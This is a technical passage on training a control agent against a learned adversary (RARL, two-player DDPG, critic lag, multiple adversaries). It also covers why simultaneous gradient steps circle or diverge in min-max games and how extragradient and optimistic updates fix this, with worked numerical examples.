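In training, the agent follows the gradient ∇θ J upward to increase J, and the adversary follows ∇ω J downward to decrease it. Computing these gradients exactly is infeasible because J is an average over every run the two policies could produce, so both must be estimated from simulated runs. What each player experiences in those runs depends on the other player.

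### Both gradients from the same runs

Suppose both policies are random, and the simulator records the states and actions of one run. The probability of that run is

p(run) = p(s₀) ∏ₜ π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ν_ω(bₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, bₜ).

The gradient of an expected return equals the expectation of R ∇ log p. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which θ appears only in the π_θ terms and ω only in the ν_ω terms. Everything else drops out:

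∇θ J = E[ R Σₜ ∇θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ],
∇ω J = E[ R Σₜ ∇ω log ν_ω(bₜ | sₜ) ].

This is REINFORCE applied once per player, and one batch of runs is enough for both. Each player's update uses only that player's actions and the return, so it doesn't require access to the other player's network.

The estimates are very noisy. In the one-step game J = (θ − ω)², for example, suppose the players draw their actions from normal distributions centred on θ and ω with standard deviation 0.1. When θ − ω = 1, the true gradient for θ is 2, but the estimate from a single run has a standard deviation of about 11. Averaging about 3,000 runs reduces the standard error to a tenth of the gradient.

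Subtracting the average return from R before multiplying by ∇θ log π_θ leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because ∇θ log π_θ averages to zero. The subtraction cuts the standard deviation to 3.5 and the number of runs needed to about 300. In longer tasks, a critic estimates this baseline for each state.

The formulas are exact only for runs that the current θ and ω produced. Methods that use these formulas therefore discard their data after each update or keep each update small. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which RARL uses, limits how far one update can change the policy's action probabilities. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has the same purpose but is simpler.

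### DDPG with two players

DDPG stores past steps in a replay buffer and reuses them, so it learns more from each run. Because its policies are deterministic, it computes the gradient from the critic rather than from log-probabilities. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* derives the two-player version, and Kamalaruban and colleagues write it out line by line for NR-MDP.

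Write μ_θ(s) for the agent's command and ν_ω(s) for the adversary's. The simulator adds exploration noise to both, executes the mixture ā = (1 − δ)a + δb, and stores (s, ā, r, s′). In NR-MDP the physics and the reward depend only on ā, so a single critic Q(s, ā) can serve both players. It learns from the target

y = r + γ Q′(s′, (1 − δ)μ_θ′(s′) + δν_ω′(s′)),

where the primes on Q, θ and ω mark slowly updated copies of the networks. If s′ ends the run, the target is just r. The chain rule then gives

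∇θ J ≈ (1 − δ) · average of ∇θ μ_θ(s) ∇ā Q(s, ā),
∇ω J ≈ δ · average of ∇ω ν_ω(s) ∇ā Q(s, ā),

with ā set to the current mixture in each sampled state. The slope ∇ā Q is the same for both players, and they push the executed action in opposite directions along it.

At δ = 0.1, the agent's raw gradient has a factor of 0.9 and the adversary's has a factor of 0.1. Suppose the slope is 2 in some state and each player adjusts its command directly. A plain gradient step raises the agent's command by 1.8η and lowers the adversary's by 0.2η. The mixture applies the same factors again, so the agent's step raises the executed action by 1.62η and the adversary's lowers it by 0.02η, a ratio of 81 to 1.

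Adaptive step sizes largely remove the first of these two factors. Kamalaruban and colleagues update the players of their gradient descent-ascent baseline with RMSProp, which divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size:

m ← 0.999 m + 0.001 g², step = 10⁻⁴ · g / √(m + 10⁻⁸).

Multiplying every g by 0.1 also multiplies √m by 0.1, and the two cancel unless the gradients are so small (around 10⁻⁴ or less) that the constant 10⁻⁸ matters. When they cancel, both commands move at similar speeds, and the ratio falls to 9 to 1, the ratio of the mixture itself. Lowering δ therefore weakens the adversary without slowing its learning, so its learning rate is chosen separately.

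PR-MDP has the same factors, but each player's gradient is evaluated at its own action, since the simulator executes one action or the other. If the adversary applies forces instead, the critic must take both actions as input. Lee and Lee use Q(s, a, b) and update the agent with ∇a Q and the adversary with ∇b Q, neither of which is scaled by δ.

### Taking turns

RARL does not update both players from the same runs. Pinto and colleagues start from random weights and repeat two phases:

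1. Hold ω fixed. Collect a batch of runs with both players acting, keep the agent's actions and rewards, and update θ. Do this N_μ times.
2. Hold θ fixed. Collect new runs, keep the adversary's actions and the negated rewards, and update ω. Do this N_ν times.

Within a phase, the opponent is part of the dynamics, so any one-player method can update the player being trained. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same loop with PPO in place of TRPO.

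One option is to update the two players in turn, one step each. The other is to train the adversary almost to a best response before every agent update, which takes far more runs. Suppose a batch has 20 runs, the agent needs 500 updates, and 200 adversary updates come close to a best response.

| Schedule | Runs per agent update | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| One update each from shared runs | 20 | 10,000 |
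| RARL with N_μ = N_ν | 40 | 20,000 |
| Adversary close to a best response | 4,020 | 2,010,000 |

In practice the last figure can be much lower, because the adversary can start from its previous weights and reuse stored data. The three schedules would also need different numbers of agent updates.

The expensive schedule has one real advantage. If the adversary has a unique best response ω*(θ), then

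∇θ [ min over ω of J(θ, ω) ] = ∇θ J(θ, ω*(θ)),

because at the minimum a small change in ω has no first-order effect on J. The agent is then climbing its worst-case return, which is what the engineer wants. With only one adversary step at a time, the agent climbs its return against whatever the adversary currently does, and the pair may circle instead of settling, for reasons the next section explains.

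RARL lies between these two. Reddi and colleagues trace its alternation to fictitious play, an old heuristic from game theory that often works but does not guarantee convergence. Classical fictitious play responds to the average of the opponent's past play, while RARL responds only to the opponent's latest policy, so it has less protection against cycling through the same policies. Alternation can fail even in simple linear control problems (covered in a later section).

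There is little experimental evidence on the schedule. Tessler and colleagues gave the agent N steps for each adversary step, and settled on a ratio of 1:1 for NR-MDP and 10:1 for PR-MDP after tuning on Hopper. Extra agent steps bring the agent closer to a best response, which approximates the min-max order of play. Under their theory, the order should not matter for PR-MDP. When they gave the extra steps to the adversary instead, the policies got worse. But the total number of steps was the same, so the agent had fewer updates, and either that or the change in order could explain the result.

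Two studies point to similar trade-offs, though their adversaries falsify sensor readings rather than perturb the dynamics. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports good results from updating the adversary at every step, and slightly more stable training from resetting and retraining it every 1,000 to 2,000 steps. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), self-play produced the strongest adversary, which ended up dominating the agent. Such an adversary is useful for testing, but an agent that always loses to it may learn little.

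### The RARL experiments

Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with plain TRPO on five MuJoCo tasks. Training ran for 100 iterations on InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) and 500 on the other tasks, with 50 random seeds per task. The table gives the returns and standard deviations for each method's best policy without any disturbance.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Force components | Plain TRPO | RARL |
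|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | middle of the pole | 2 | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 6 | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | centre of the body | 3 | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | foot | 2 | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | both feet | 4 | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

RARL's best policy was 7% better on HalfCheetah and 8% better on Walker2d, and about 1% worse on Swimmer and Hopper. However, its mean over all 50 seeds was higher on all four tasks other than InvertedPendulum, and on Hopper its results also varied much less between seeds. So the adversary seems mainly to have made bad training runs rarer, which is useful in itself because at the time only a small fraction of Walker2d runs produced a stable walk.

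Next they froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's policies held up better than the TRPO policies, partly because RARL's agents had trained against adversaries of the same kind, pushing at the same points.

The more interesting test removed the adversary and ran policies trained at the standard masses with a different torso mass, or a different pole mass on InvertedPendulum. RARL's returns fell less than TRPO's as the mass moved away from its training value. They also fell less when friction changed on the three bodies with legs, where the TRPO policies lost a lot of return. When mass and friction changed together, on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL had higher returns for most combinations. Pinto and colleagues plot the adversary, mass and friction results without printing the values, so the size of these gains is hard to state precisely.

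The learned adversary on InvertedPendulum also pushed in sensible directions. When the cart was at rest and the pole was tilted, it pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to stay under the pole. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, since the agent could have slowed down.

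A comparison with plain TRPO shows that training with this adversary beat training with no disturbance. It does not show whether the adversary had to be learned, because no agent trained against random forces or randomised masses. Both methods trained for the same number of iterations, but the paper does not give N_μ, N_ν or the number of runs per batch, so RARL may have used considerably more data. All the tests took place in simulation.

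Later comparisons are less favorable than these 2017 results. Lee and Lee reran RARL with DDPG, alternating in blocks of ten episodes with 20 seeds. As the previous section described, it made almost no difference on a single pole, and random pushes often beat it on a two-link pole. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) tested a single adversary that adds its actions to the agent's commands. They used ten seeds on Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah and found no consistent gain in robustness. So the 2017 experiments are good evidence that a learned adversary can help, but weaker evidence that it is the best use of the same computing time.

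### Data from old opponents

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the physics stays the same, so a stored step remains a valid example of what an action does. With a learning adversary, whether a stored step remains valid depends on what the critic takes as input.

*UACER* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a relative of DDPG with random policies, and gives each player critics that take only that player's own action as input. Each critic therefore treats the opponent as part of the dynamics. Suppose an action earned 8 against an old adversary and earns 2 against the current one. If three quarters of the stored examples come from the old adversary, the critic learns a value of 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5, and the agent keeps choosing an action that no longer works. *UACER* keeps a separate buffer for each player, but the agent's buffer can still hold steps from rounds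 against earlier adversaries, so this does not solve the problem by itself.

A critic that takes the executed action, or both players' actions, as input avoids this error. The stored r and s′ are correct for the stored actions regardless of which policies chose them, and the target uses recent copies of both policies to choose the actions at s′.

The mix of states is still out of date. Kamalaruban and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps with a buffer that holds a million, so nothing ever left it. At the end of training, a random batch of 128 steps contained on average 64 from the first half, when the agent was less skilled and the adversary was different. The gradient formula averages over states that the current pair visits. If early agents mostly fell over, the players spend much of their training on states they no longer reach. A smaller buffer would help, but the data would be less varied.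 TRPO and PPO mostly avoid the problem by collecting new runs for every update, which is one reason they need so many runs.

### A critic that lags behind both players

Even with perfect data, the critic is always estimating the value of a pair of policies that has just changed. The slowly updated network copies used to compute its targets add to the delay. In Kamalaruban and colleagues' DDPG experiments, each copy keeps 99.9% of its old weights at every update, so it lags a steadily moving weight by about 1,000 updates. At a typical RMSProp step of 10⁻⁴, the gap is about 0.1 per weight.

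With one player, the lag usually means that the critic's estimates don't yet reflect the agent's improvement, and with two, they don't reflect the adversary's either. If the adversary has just found a way to topple the robot, the critic still assigns a high value to the old gait, so the agent gets no signal to change it. TD3 reduces the lag by updating the policies less often than the critic.

Direct measurements of this lag are scarce, but there is evidence that value estimates get worse under an adversary. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, which equals their mean minus half the gap between them. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* argues that adversaries widen this gap and so make the targets too low. It adds a penalty on the squared difference between the critics. On the Walker-Run task, the best penalty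 raised the average score over changed physics from 214 to 264, but one ten times stronger lowered it to 205. These results are suggestive at best, given five seeds and standard deviations around 50.

Wu and colleagues saw larger effects when they modified QARL, a method by Reddi and colleagues that makes the adversary gradually more rational. They replaced the usual pair of critics with a larger, more varied group, averaged the critics' estimates, and added a gradually shrinking bonus for disagreement among them. Against newly trained adversaries, this raised the average return from 254 to 342 on Walker-Run and from 9 to 97 on Hopper-Hop, but only from 293 to 313 on Cheetah-Run. Better value estimates helped, though a group of critics might also help without an adversary.

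Their data also suggest that much of the instability on three tasks was present even in plain SAC, which has no adversary. They measured the average percentage drop in performance from one evaluation to the next. RARL's drops were slightly larger than SAC's on Walker-Run (3.9% against 3.4%) and Cheetah-Run (6.9% against 4.5%), but smaller on Hopper-Hop (30% against 33%). These differences were smaller than the spread between seeds.

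### Overfitting to the current adversary

The gradient ∇θ J(θ, ω) reflects only one adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the current adversary always blows from the north, the agent learns to lean north. It then leans north in calm weather too, and a south wind knocks it over.

Training to convergence against one fixed wind can make an agent less robust than never training against wind. Suppose the agent's lean is x, the wind w is −1 or 1 (0 in still air), and the return is −(x + w)². Against w = 1 the best lean is x = −1, with a return of 0, but the same lean earns −1 in still air and −4 against w = −1. An agent trained only in still air learns to stand upright, at x = 0. It earns 0 in still air and −1 against either wind, which is the best worst case of any lean.

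Alternating phases can produce this directly. The longer the agent trains against a frozen adversary, the closer it gets to x = −1. The adversary then switches to the other wind, and the agent follows. Drawing the adversary's actions at random from a bell curve does not help much. If the curve is narrow, the agent can still lean against the mean wind. If it is wide, the gusts cancel out over time, so the agent never learns to expect a strong, steady wind from one side.

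Vinitsky and colleagues found that new adversaries could easily exploit agents trained with a single adversary. They instead train several adversaries from different random starting weights and draw one for each run. If the agent overcompensates for one adversary, another can gain by pushing the opposite way. After each batch, PPO updates the agent on all the runs and each adversary on the runs it took part in. With ten adversaries, each learns from about a tenth of the data, so adding adversaries makes each one weaker unless the number of runs also increases.

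## Why simultaneous gradient steps circle or diverge

When the agent and the adversary update at the same time, each responds to the other's previous strategy. In the simplest game with a saddle point, that delay is enough to keep them from reaching the saddle point, even with exact gradients.

### The game J = θω

Let θ and ω be single numbers and J = θω. The saddle point is (0, 0), because if either player chooses 0 the return is 0 whatever the other does. The gradients are ∇θ J = ω and ∇ω J = θ, so simultaneous GDA is

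θ ← θ + ηω, ω ← ω − ηθ,

with the old values on both right-hand sides. Suppose θ = 1 and ω = 0. The adversary lowers ω to make the product negative. Once ω is negative, the agent lowers θ, and it continues until θ is negative too. Now the adversary does better with a positive ω, so it turns around, and later the agent follows. After one step the squared distance from the saddle point is

(θ + ηω)² + (ω − ηθ)² = (1 + η²)(θ² + ω²).

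The cross terms cancel, so every step moves the players farther from the solution, wherever they are. Each step follows the tangent to a circle around the saddle point, so it ends outside that circle. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 over 100 steps. The players make a full turn around the saddle point roughly every 63 steps.

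If the agent instead moves first and the adversary responds to the new θ, expanding the squares shows that θ² + ω² + ηθω stays constant, so the pair moves around an ellipse. With η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), the distance from the origin stays between 0.976 and 1.026. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves that simultaneous steps diverge geometrically and that alternating steps remain bounded without converging. The alternating result needs η below 2, because at η = 2 the curve is no longer closed and the iterates diverge.

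RARL's alternating phases behave like larger steps. While ω is fixed, J is linear in θ, so N agent updates in a row equal one update with step size Nη. With η = 0.1 and N = 10 for both players, if (θ, ω) starts at (1, 0), it visits (1, −1), (0, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1) before returning to (1, 0). With N = 20 it moves outward through (1, −2), (−3, 4), (5, −6) and so on, so longer phases can turn a bounded cycle into a divergent one.

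### What averaging does

A classical remedy for circling is to keep the average of all the iterates. In this game each simultaneous step equals η times the current position, turned by 90 degrees. After t steps, the distance of the average from (0, 0) is therefore

(distance between the first and last points) / (ηt).

Nearly the same formula holds for alternating steps. Its numerator is bounded, so the average converges to the saddle point at a rate of 1/t and is at most about 0.02 away after 1,000 steps. For simultaneous steps the numerator grows exponentially, and the average is 0.26 from the saddle point after 100 steps, 1.4 after 1,000 and about 105 after 2,000. Its early values would therefore wrongly suggest convergence.

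Gidel, Berard and colleagues prove that if both players' parameters are clipped to a bounded range, the equilibrium gap of the averaged parameters falls to a level proportional to the step size. The proof applies to monotone games, where J is concave in θ and convex in ω. It does not cover neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour.

The LookAhead method makes better use of the average by restarting from it. It takes k ordinary steps, then moves to the point a fraction α of the way from the start to the finish. With η = 0.1, 31 simultaneous steps make almost half a turn, so the midpoint (α = 1/2) is only about 9% as far from the centre as the start. Sanyal, Sidahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games*, choose k and α from the frequency of the oscillation. They prove convergence for smooth monotone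 games if α is below 1 − 1/k and the step is small enough.

### Curvature and the largest safe step

The same analysis works near any point z* where F is zero. Let A be the Jacobian of F at that point, the matrix of its first derivatives:

| | change in θ | change in ω |
|---|---|---|
| agent's part of F | −∇²θθ J | −∇²θω J |
| adversary's part of F | ∇²ωθ J | ∇²ωω J |

A small deviation d from z* becomes (I − ηA)d after one step. If A has a pair of eigenvalues μ ± ik, the squared size of that component changes by the factor

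(1 − ημ)² + η²k² = 1 − 2ημ + η²(μ² + k²).

The number μ gives the strength of the pull towards z*, and k gives the speed of rotation. The factor is below 1 only if

η < 2μ/(μ² + k²).

*Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2018) derives an equivalent limit on the step size. When there are many eigenvalues, the step size must stay below the smallest of their limits, and if any μ is negative, no step size makes the method converge.

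For example, J = θω − 0.05θ² + 0.05ω² gives eigenvalues 0.1 ± i, so the updates converge only if η is below 0.2/1.01 ≈ 0.198. The best step size is 0.099, and it takes about 139 updates to halve the distance to the solution. Without the θω term, which causes the rotation, any step size below 20 would converge, and a step size of 10 would reach the solution in one update.

The pull inwards is proportional to the step size η, and the push outwards to η². If μ is positive, a small enough step makes the pull stronger than the push. In the pure bilinear game μ is 0, so there is only the push. Lowering η from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the growth in distance per turn from 37% to 3%, but each turn takes 628 steps and the players still never get closer to the equilibrium. If the steps shrink so fast that their squares have a finite sum, the players end up circling the equilibrium at a fixed distance.

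Regularisation can add curvature, for instance by subtracting (μ/2)|θ|² from J and adding (μ/2)|ω|². This penalises large parameters for both players and damps the rotation, but also moves the solution. With μ = 0.1, the saddle point of (θ − 1)(ω − 1) moves from (1, 1) to about (0.89, 1.09).

Regularising one player can be enough to make simultaneous steps converge. The game J = θω − 0.05θ² has curvature only for the agent, and simultaneous steps converge for step sizes η below 0.1. *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* (Feng, Ou and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Wang and Chizat that such partial curvature is generically sufficient for local convergence.

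### Why Adam does not help

Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, combines the RMSProp scaling from the previous section with momentum. Momentum replaces the gradient g with a running average m ← βm + (1 − β)g, where β is usually 0.9. Neither the scaling nor the momentum pulls the iterates towards the saddle point.

Far from the saddle point, Adam's scaling makes each parameter move by about η in the direction set by its gradient's sign. On J = θω, very small steps like this keep |θ| + |ω| constant, so the players trace a diamond instead of a circle. Close to the saddle point, the gradients become so small that the constant ε under Adam's square root dominates. Adam then acts like plain GDA with momentum and a step of η/√ε. Feng and colleagues prove that Adam diverges on every bilinear game, whatever Adam's settings.

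Momentum makes matters worse, because the running average includes gradients from when the opponent was somewhere else. For games with curvature, Feng and colleagues derive the limit

η/√ε < 2μ(1 − β²) / [(1 + β²)(μ² + k²) + 2β(k² − μ²)].

At β = 0 this is the step-size limit for plain GDA. For μ = 0.1 and k = 1, raising β to 0.9 lowers the limit from 0.198 to about 0.0105. In ordinary minimisation, by contrast, more momentum allows larger steps.

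Kamalaruban and colleagues use RMSProp with a step size η of 10⁻⁴ and a constant ε of 10⁻⁸, which gives η/√ε = 1. That is five times the limit for this example, so their optimiser would not settle there even though the game has curvature. This calculation assumes exact gradients. With noisy gradients, the typical gradient size stays well above ε, which makes the effective step smaller.

Less momentum is worth trying. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues prove that alternating steps converge on bilinear games if one player has momentum of −½ and the step is not too large. Both momentum papers also include experiments on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator trains against a second network that is trained to spot its fakes. Low or negative momentum generally gave better images. This may not carry over to robot policies, but setting β to 0 is easy to test.

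### Different learning rates

Let the agent's step size be a and the adversary's b. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues point out that only the product ab matters on a bilinear game, so multiplying one step size and dividing the other by the same factor changes nothing. When the game has curvature, the ratio a/b can determine whether training converges.

In an example from Jin and colleagues, with the sign flipped so that the agent maximises, the return is J = θ² − 5θω + ω². The adversary's best response to θ is ω = 2.5θ, so the agent's worst-case return is −5.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0. But (0, 0) is not a saddle point, because with ω fixed at 0 the agent would earn θ² and gain by moving away from θ = 0.

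Near (0, 0), the eigenvalues with the step sizes included have real part b − a. If the agent learns at least as fast as the adversary (a ≥ b), the pair spirals outward. If the adversary learns faster (b > a), the pair converges when the steps are small enough, which for b = 2a means a below about 0.048.

Jin and colleagues call a point like this a local minimax point. With the agent committing first, the definition has two parts: ω* must be a local best response to θ*, and θ* must be a local maximum of

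min of J(θ, ω) over all ω within ε of ω*,

for every small enough ε. If J has strictly positive curvature in ω, it suffices that F is zero and that

∇²θθ J − ∇²θω J (∇²ωω J)⁻¹ ∇²ωθ J

is negative definite. This expression is the curvature of J in θ after the adversary has adjusted its response. Every local saddle point is also a local minimax point. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) interprets the player who commits first as doing robust optimisation against infinitesimally small changes by the other, which is a local version of the engineer's problem.

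As b/a goes to infinity, the stable points of GDA with small steps become exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. This supports giving the adversary the higher learning rate. But Jin and colleagues also show that no fixed ratio works for every game. The degenerate cases, where J is flat in some direction of ω, are probably common, since neural networks often have weights that can change with little effect on behaviour.

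Gradient steps may not come to rest at the policy with the best worst case. In the previous section's wind example, the worst-case return has a kink at the most robust lean, x = 0, where the two winds are equally harmful. The gradient there is nonzero under either wind alone, but training against both at once makes the two gradients cancel, which is another reason to use several adversaries.

### Cycles and false solutions

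The circles of J = θω are fragile, since a little curvature turns them into spirals. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, construct cycles that survive small changes to the game. In the notation used here, one of their examples is

J = θω + c(θ²/2 − θ⁴/4),

where c is a small positive number. F is zero only at (0, 0). Near that point the θ² term pushes the agent outward, and further out the θ⁴ term pulls it back. The two effects balance at a distance of about √(4/3) ≈ 1.15, and the players circle there. Yet θ = 0 has the best worst-case return, because for any other θ the adversary can pick an ω of the opposite sign. So GDA moves away from the point the engineer wants and stays on a loop that contains no solution.

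Other update rules can also get trapped in such cycles. Hsieh and colleagues prove that with small, shrinking steps, alternating updates, several updates per turn and the extragradient method all converge to such a cycle with high probability if they start near it. In their simulations, Adam also failed to escape.

The second example has a stable solution, but an unstable cycle surrounds it. Runs that start outside this cycle are repelled and end up on a larger, stable cycle. Averaging can hide the cycling, because the average over a cycle may settle at a point where F is not zero.

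A run can also converge to something that is not an equilibrium. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) examined trained GANs and found that the generator never reached a local minimum of its own loss, though the images were still good. The generator usually ended at a saddle point of that loss, where it could have improved against a fixed opponent, but the opponent's responses made the pair stable. The game J = θ² − 5θω + ω² shows how this can happen, since θ = 0 is the agent's worst choice against a fixed ω = 0 and yet gives it the best possible guarantee.

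### What can happen in a policy game

Undamped rotation can occur in matching pennies. If the players show heads with probabilities p and q, the expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is J = θω with θ = 2p − 1 and ω = 2q − 1. Computing p with a neural network does not add curvature. At the equilibrium, the agent earns the same with every p, so J is flat in the agent's weights. The same is true whenever both players randomise between equally good actions.

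Circling and divergence are probably milder in many control tasks. If the reward penalizes large torques, as it often does in locomotion, the penalty can somewhat damp the agent's updates. RARL caps the adversary's forces but doesn't penalize them.

Divergence also looks different because simulated motors and adversaries have limits, so behaviour cannot spiral outward forever. The adversary might instead end up switching between full force to the left and full force to the right, with the agent always adapted to the previous direction.

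Stable cycles and stable points that are not equilibria are also possible, because nothing about neural-network policies rules them out, but it is less clear how often they occur. Hsieh and colleagues left open whether the cycles they studied appear in large-scale training. Berard and colleagues measured strong rotation in GANs trained on real images, but this may not carry over to a robot and its adversary, which play a different game.

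### Recognising rotation in a training run

A return can oscillate for several reasons, and plain reinforcement learning can be unstable even without an adversary, so it helps to run the same agent without one first. If the return oscillates only in the game, the following checks take little compute compared with retraining.

| Cause | Typical sign | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | both players' behaviour swings with a steady period | play saved agents against saved adversaries |
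| Critic error | predicted values differ from actual returns | compare them on about 20 new runs |
| Overpowering adversary | the return stays near its minimum | freeze the adversary and train only the agent |

On J = θω, both parameters follow sine waves, with θ peaking a quarter of a period after ω, and the return completes two cycles per period. In a walking task, one could plot the agent's average lean and the adversary's average push and look for a similar fixed delay. Sanyal and colleagues likewise describe rotation by its frequency, rate of growth or decay, and phase shift. Halving both learning rates should also roughly double the number of updates per swing, which would be unlikely if the simulator were causing the swings.

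A stronger test pairs agents and adversaries saved at regular intervals during training. Eight of each make 64 pairings, which at 20 runs per pairing takes 1,280 runs and no further training. If the adversary is simply improving, an old agent does worse and worse against newer adversaries. If the policies are rotating, the results depend on where each one is in the cycle. On J = θω, an agent does best on average against adversaries from a quarter of a period earlier and worst against those from a quarter of a period later. It does well again against adversaries from three quarters of a period later, which is hard to explain without a cycle.

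Berard and colleagues offer a test that needs only gradients. They draw a straight line from early parameters to late ones, compute F at points along it, and plot the cosine of the angle between F and the line. The cosine changes sign near an attracting solution, and rotation adds a bump to the plot. They also check the norm of the full vector F, because one player's gradient can be close to zero while the other player's parameters are still changing. In a policy game, each point on the line needs an accurate gradient estimate, so it is usually easier to start with the table of saved policies.

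One way to test the critic is to run the current agent and adversary from a set of states and compare the discounted returns with the critic's predictions. If they disagree, the next step is to freeze both players and train only the critic on new runs. A gap that closes quickly suggests that the critic was lagging behind the players, while a gap that remains suggests a problem with its network or training targets.

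Critic lag and rotation can occur together, and the lag makes the rotation worse. If both players of J = θω use gradients that are one step old, with η = 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows by 1.4% per step instead of 0.5%. Finding an error in the critic therefore does not rule out rotation, and fixing the error may reduce the swings without ending them.

An overpowering adversary usually produces a low, flat return. One way to check for this is to freeze the adversary and train the agent alone for a while. If the return rises steadily, the agent can cope with this adversary, and the problem comes from both learning at once. If the return stays near its minimum even though the critic's predictions are accurate, the next step is to halve the adversary's force and repeat the test. A clear improvement at half strength suggests that the original limit was too high, as with the pendulum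 whose adversary could cancel the motor completely.

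## Extragradient and optimistic updates

Simultaneous gradient steps circle or diverge because each player responds to its opponent's position before the step. Extragradient and optimistic updates make each player respond to its opponent's predicted next position instead. Both methods are small changes to GDA and converge to the saddle point of J = θω.

### The implicit step

Ideally, a step would use the gradient at the point where it ends:

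z_new = z − ηF(z_new).

This is an implicit step, because z_new appears on both sides. On J = θω the field is F(θ, ω) = (−ω, θ), and solving the two equations gives

θ_new = (θ + ηω)/(1 + η²), ω_new = (ω − ηθ)/(1 + η²).

The numerators are the GDA step, which multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by 1 + η². Dividing both coordinates by 1 + η² then divides the squared distance by (1 + η²)². Overall, the implicit step divides the squared distance by 1 + η², so it converges for every step size.

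A similar argument covers all monotone games. Monotone means that ⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ 0 for any two points, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Let z* be a saddle point with F(z*) = 0. Since z = z_new + ηF(z_new), expanding the square gives

|z − z*|² = |z_new − z*|² + 2η⟨F(z_new), z_new − z*⟩ + η²|F(z_new)|².

Monotonicity makes the middle term nonnegative, so every step lowers the squared distance by at least η²|F(z_new)|².

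Finding z_new means solving a second game, in which both players are penalized for moving far from z. For two neural networks, that could take many gradient steps per update. *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) shows that extragradient and optimistic updates both approximate z_new with less computation.

### Extragradient

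Korpelevich's extragradient method of 1976 replaces the unknown z_new inside F with a guess. A GDA step supplies the guess, and the real step then starts again from z:

z̃ = z − ηF(z) (trial step)
z_new = z − ηF(z̃) (update).

With η = 0.1 and a starting point of (1, 0), the trial step changes only the adversary's parameter, giving (1, −0.1). The agent's gradient there is −0.1, so the update lowers θ and gives (0.99, −0.1). Under GDA, θ would have stayed at 1 until the second step.

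For a general starting point, substituting the trial step into the update gives

θ_new = (1 − η²)θ + ηω, ω_new = (1 − η²)ω − ηθ.

The cross terms cancel when we add the squares, so each update multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1 this factor is 0.9901, and after 100 updates the distance is about 0.61 of its starting value. The exact implicit step also gives 0.61, while simultaneous GDA gives 1.64.

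Unlike the implicit step, extragradient converges only when η is below 1. At η = 1 the factor is 1, and above that the players move outward. The best choice is η ≈ 0.71, which halves the distance about every five updates.

Extragradient is also much faster than GDA when the game has some curvature. On J = θω − 0.05θ² + 0.05ω², GDA takes about 139 updates to halve the distance to the equilibrium, even with its best step size, while extragradient with η = 0.8 takes between two and three.

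### Reusing the last gradient

Extragradient computes two gradients per update and uses the first only to find the trial point. Popov's method of 1980 saves that gradient by taking the trial step with one left over from the previous update:

z̃ₜ = zₜ − ηF(z̃ₜ₋₁), zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − ηF(z̃ₜ).

Only F(z̃ₜ) is new. Gidel, Berard and colleagues call this extrapolation from the past. Without constraints on the parameters, one can eliminate zₜ and get a rule for the trial points alone. Dropping the tildes, it is

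zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − 2ηF(zₜ) + ηF(zₜ₋₁).

*Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) proposed this update, called the optimistic gradient update, for training image generators. It can also be derived from the implicit step. If F changes over the next step as it did over the last, then F(zₜ₊₁) will be about F(zₜ) + [F(zₜ) − F(zₜ₋₁)], and substituting this estimate for F(zₜ₊₁) in the implicit step gives the same formula.

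Here are the first few updates on J = θω with η = 0.1. The first update has no previous gradient, so it uses the current one in its place.

| Updates | θ | ω | Distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.2 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.296 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.911 | −0.388 | 0.990 |

The first update is plain GDA and moves slightly outward. From the second update on, the change in the gradient reflects the adversary's drift, and the players turn inward. After 100 updates the distance is again about 0.61, with half as many gradient evaluations as extragradient. However, the range of usable step sizes is narrower, and on this game η must stay below about 0.58.

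### Convergence rates with exact gradients

The proofs assume that F doesn't change too quickly:

|F(z) − F(z′)| ≤ L|z − z′|.

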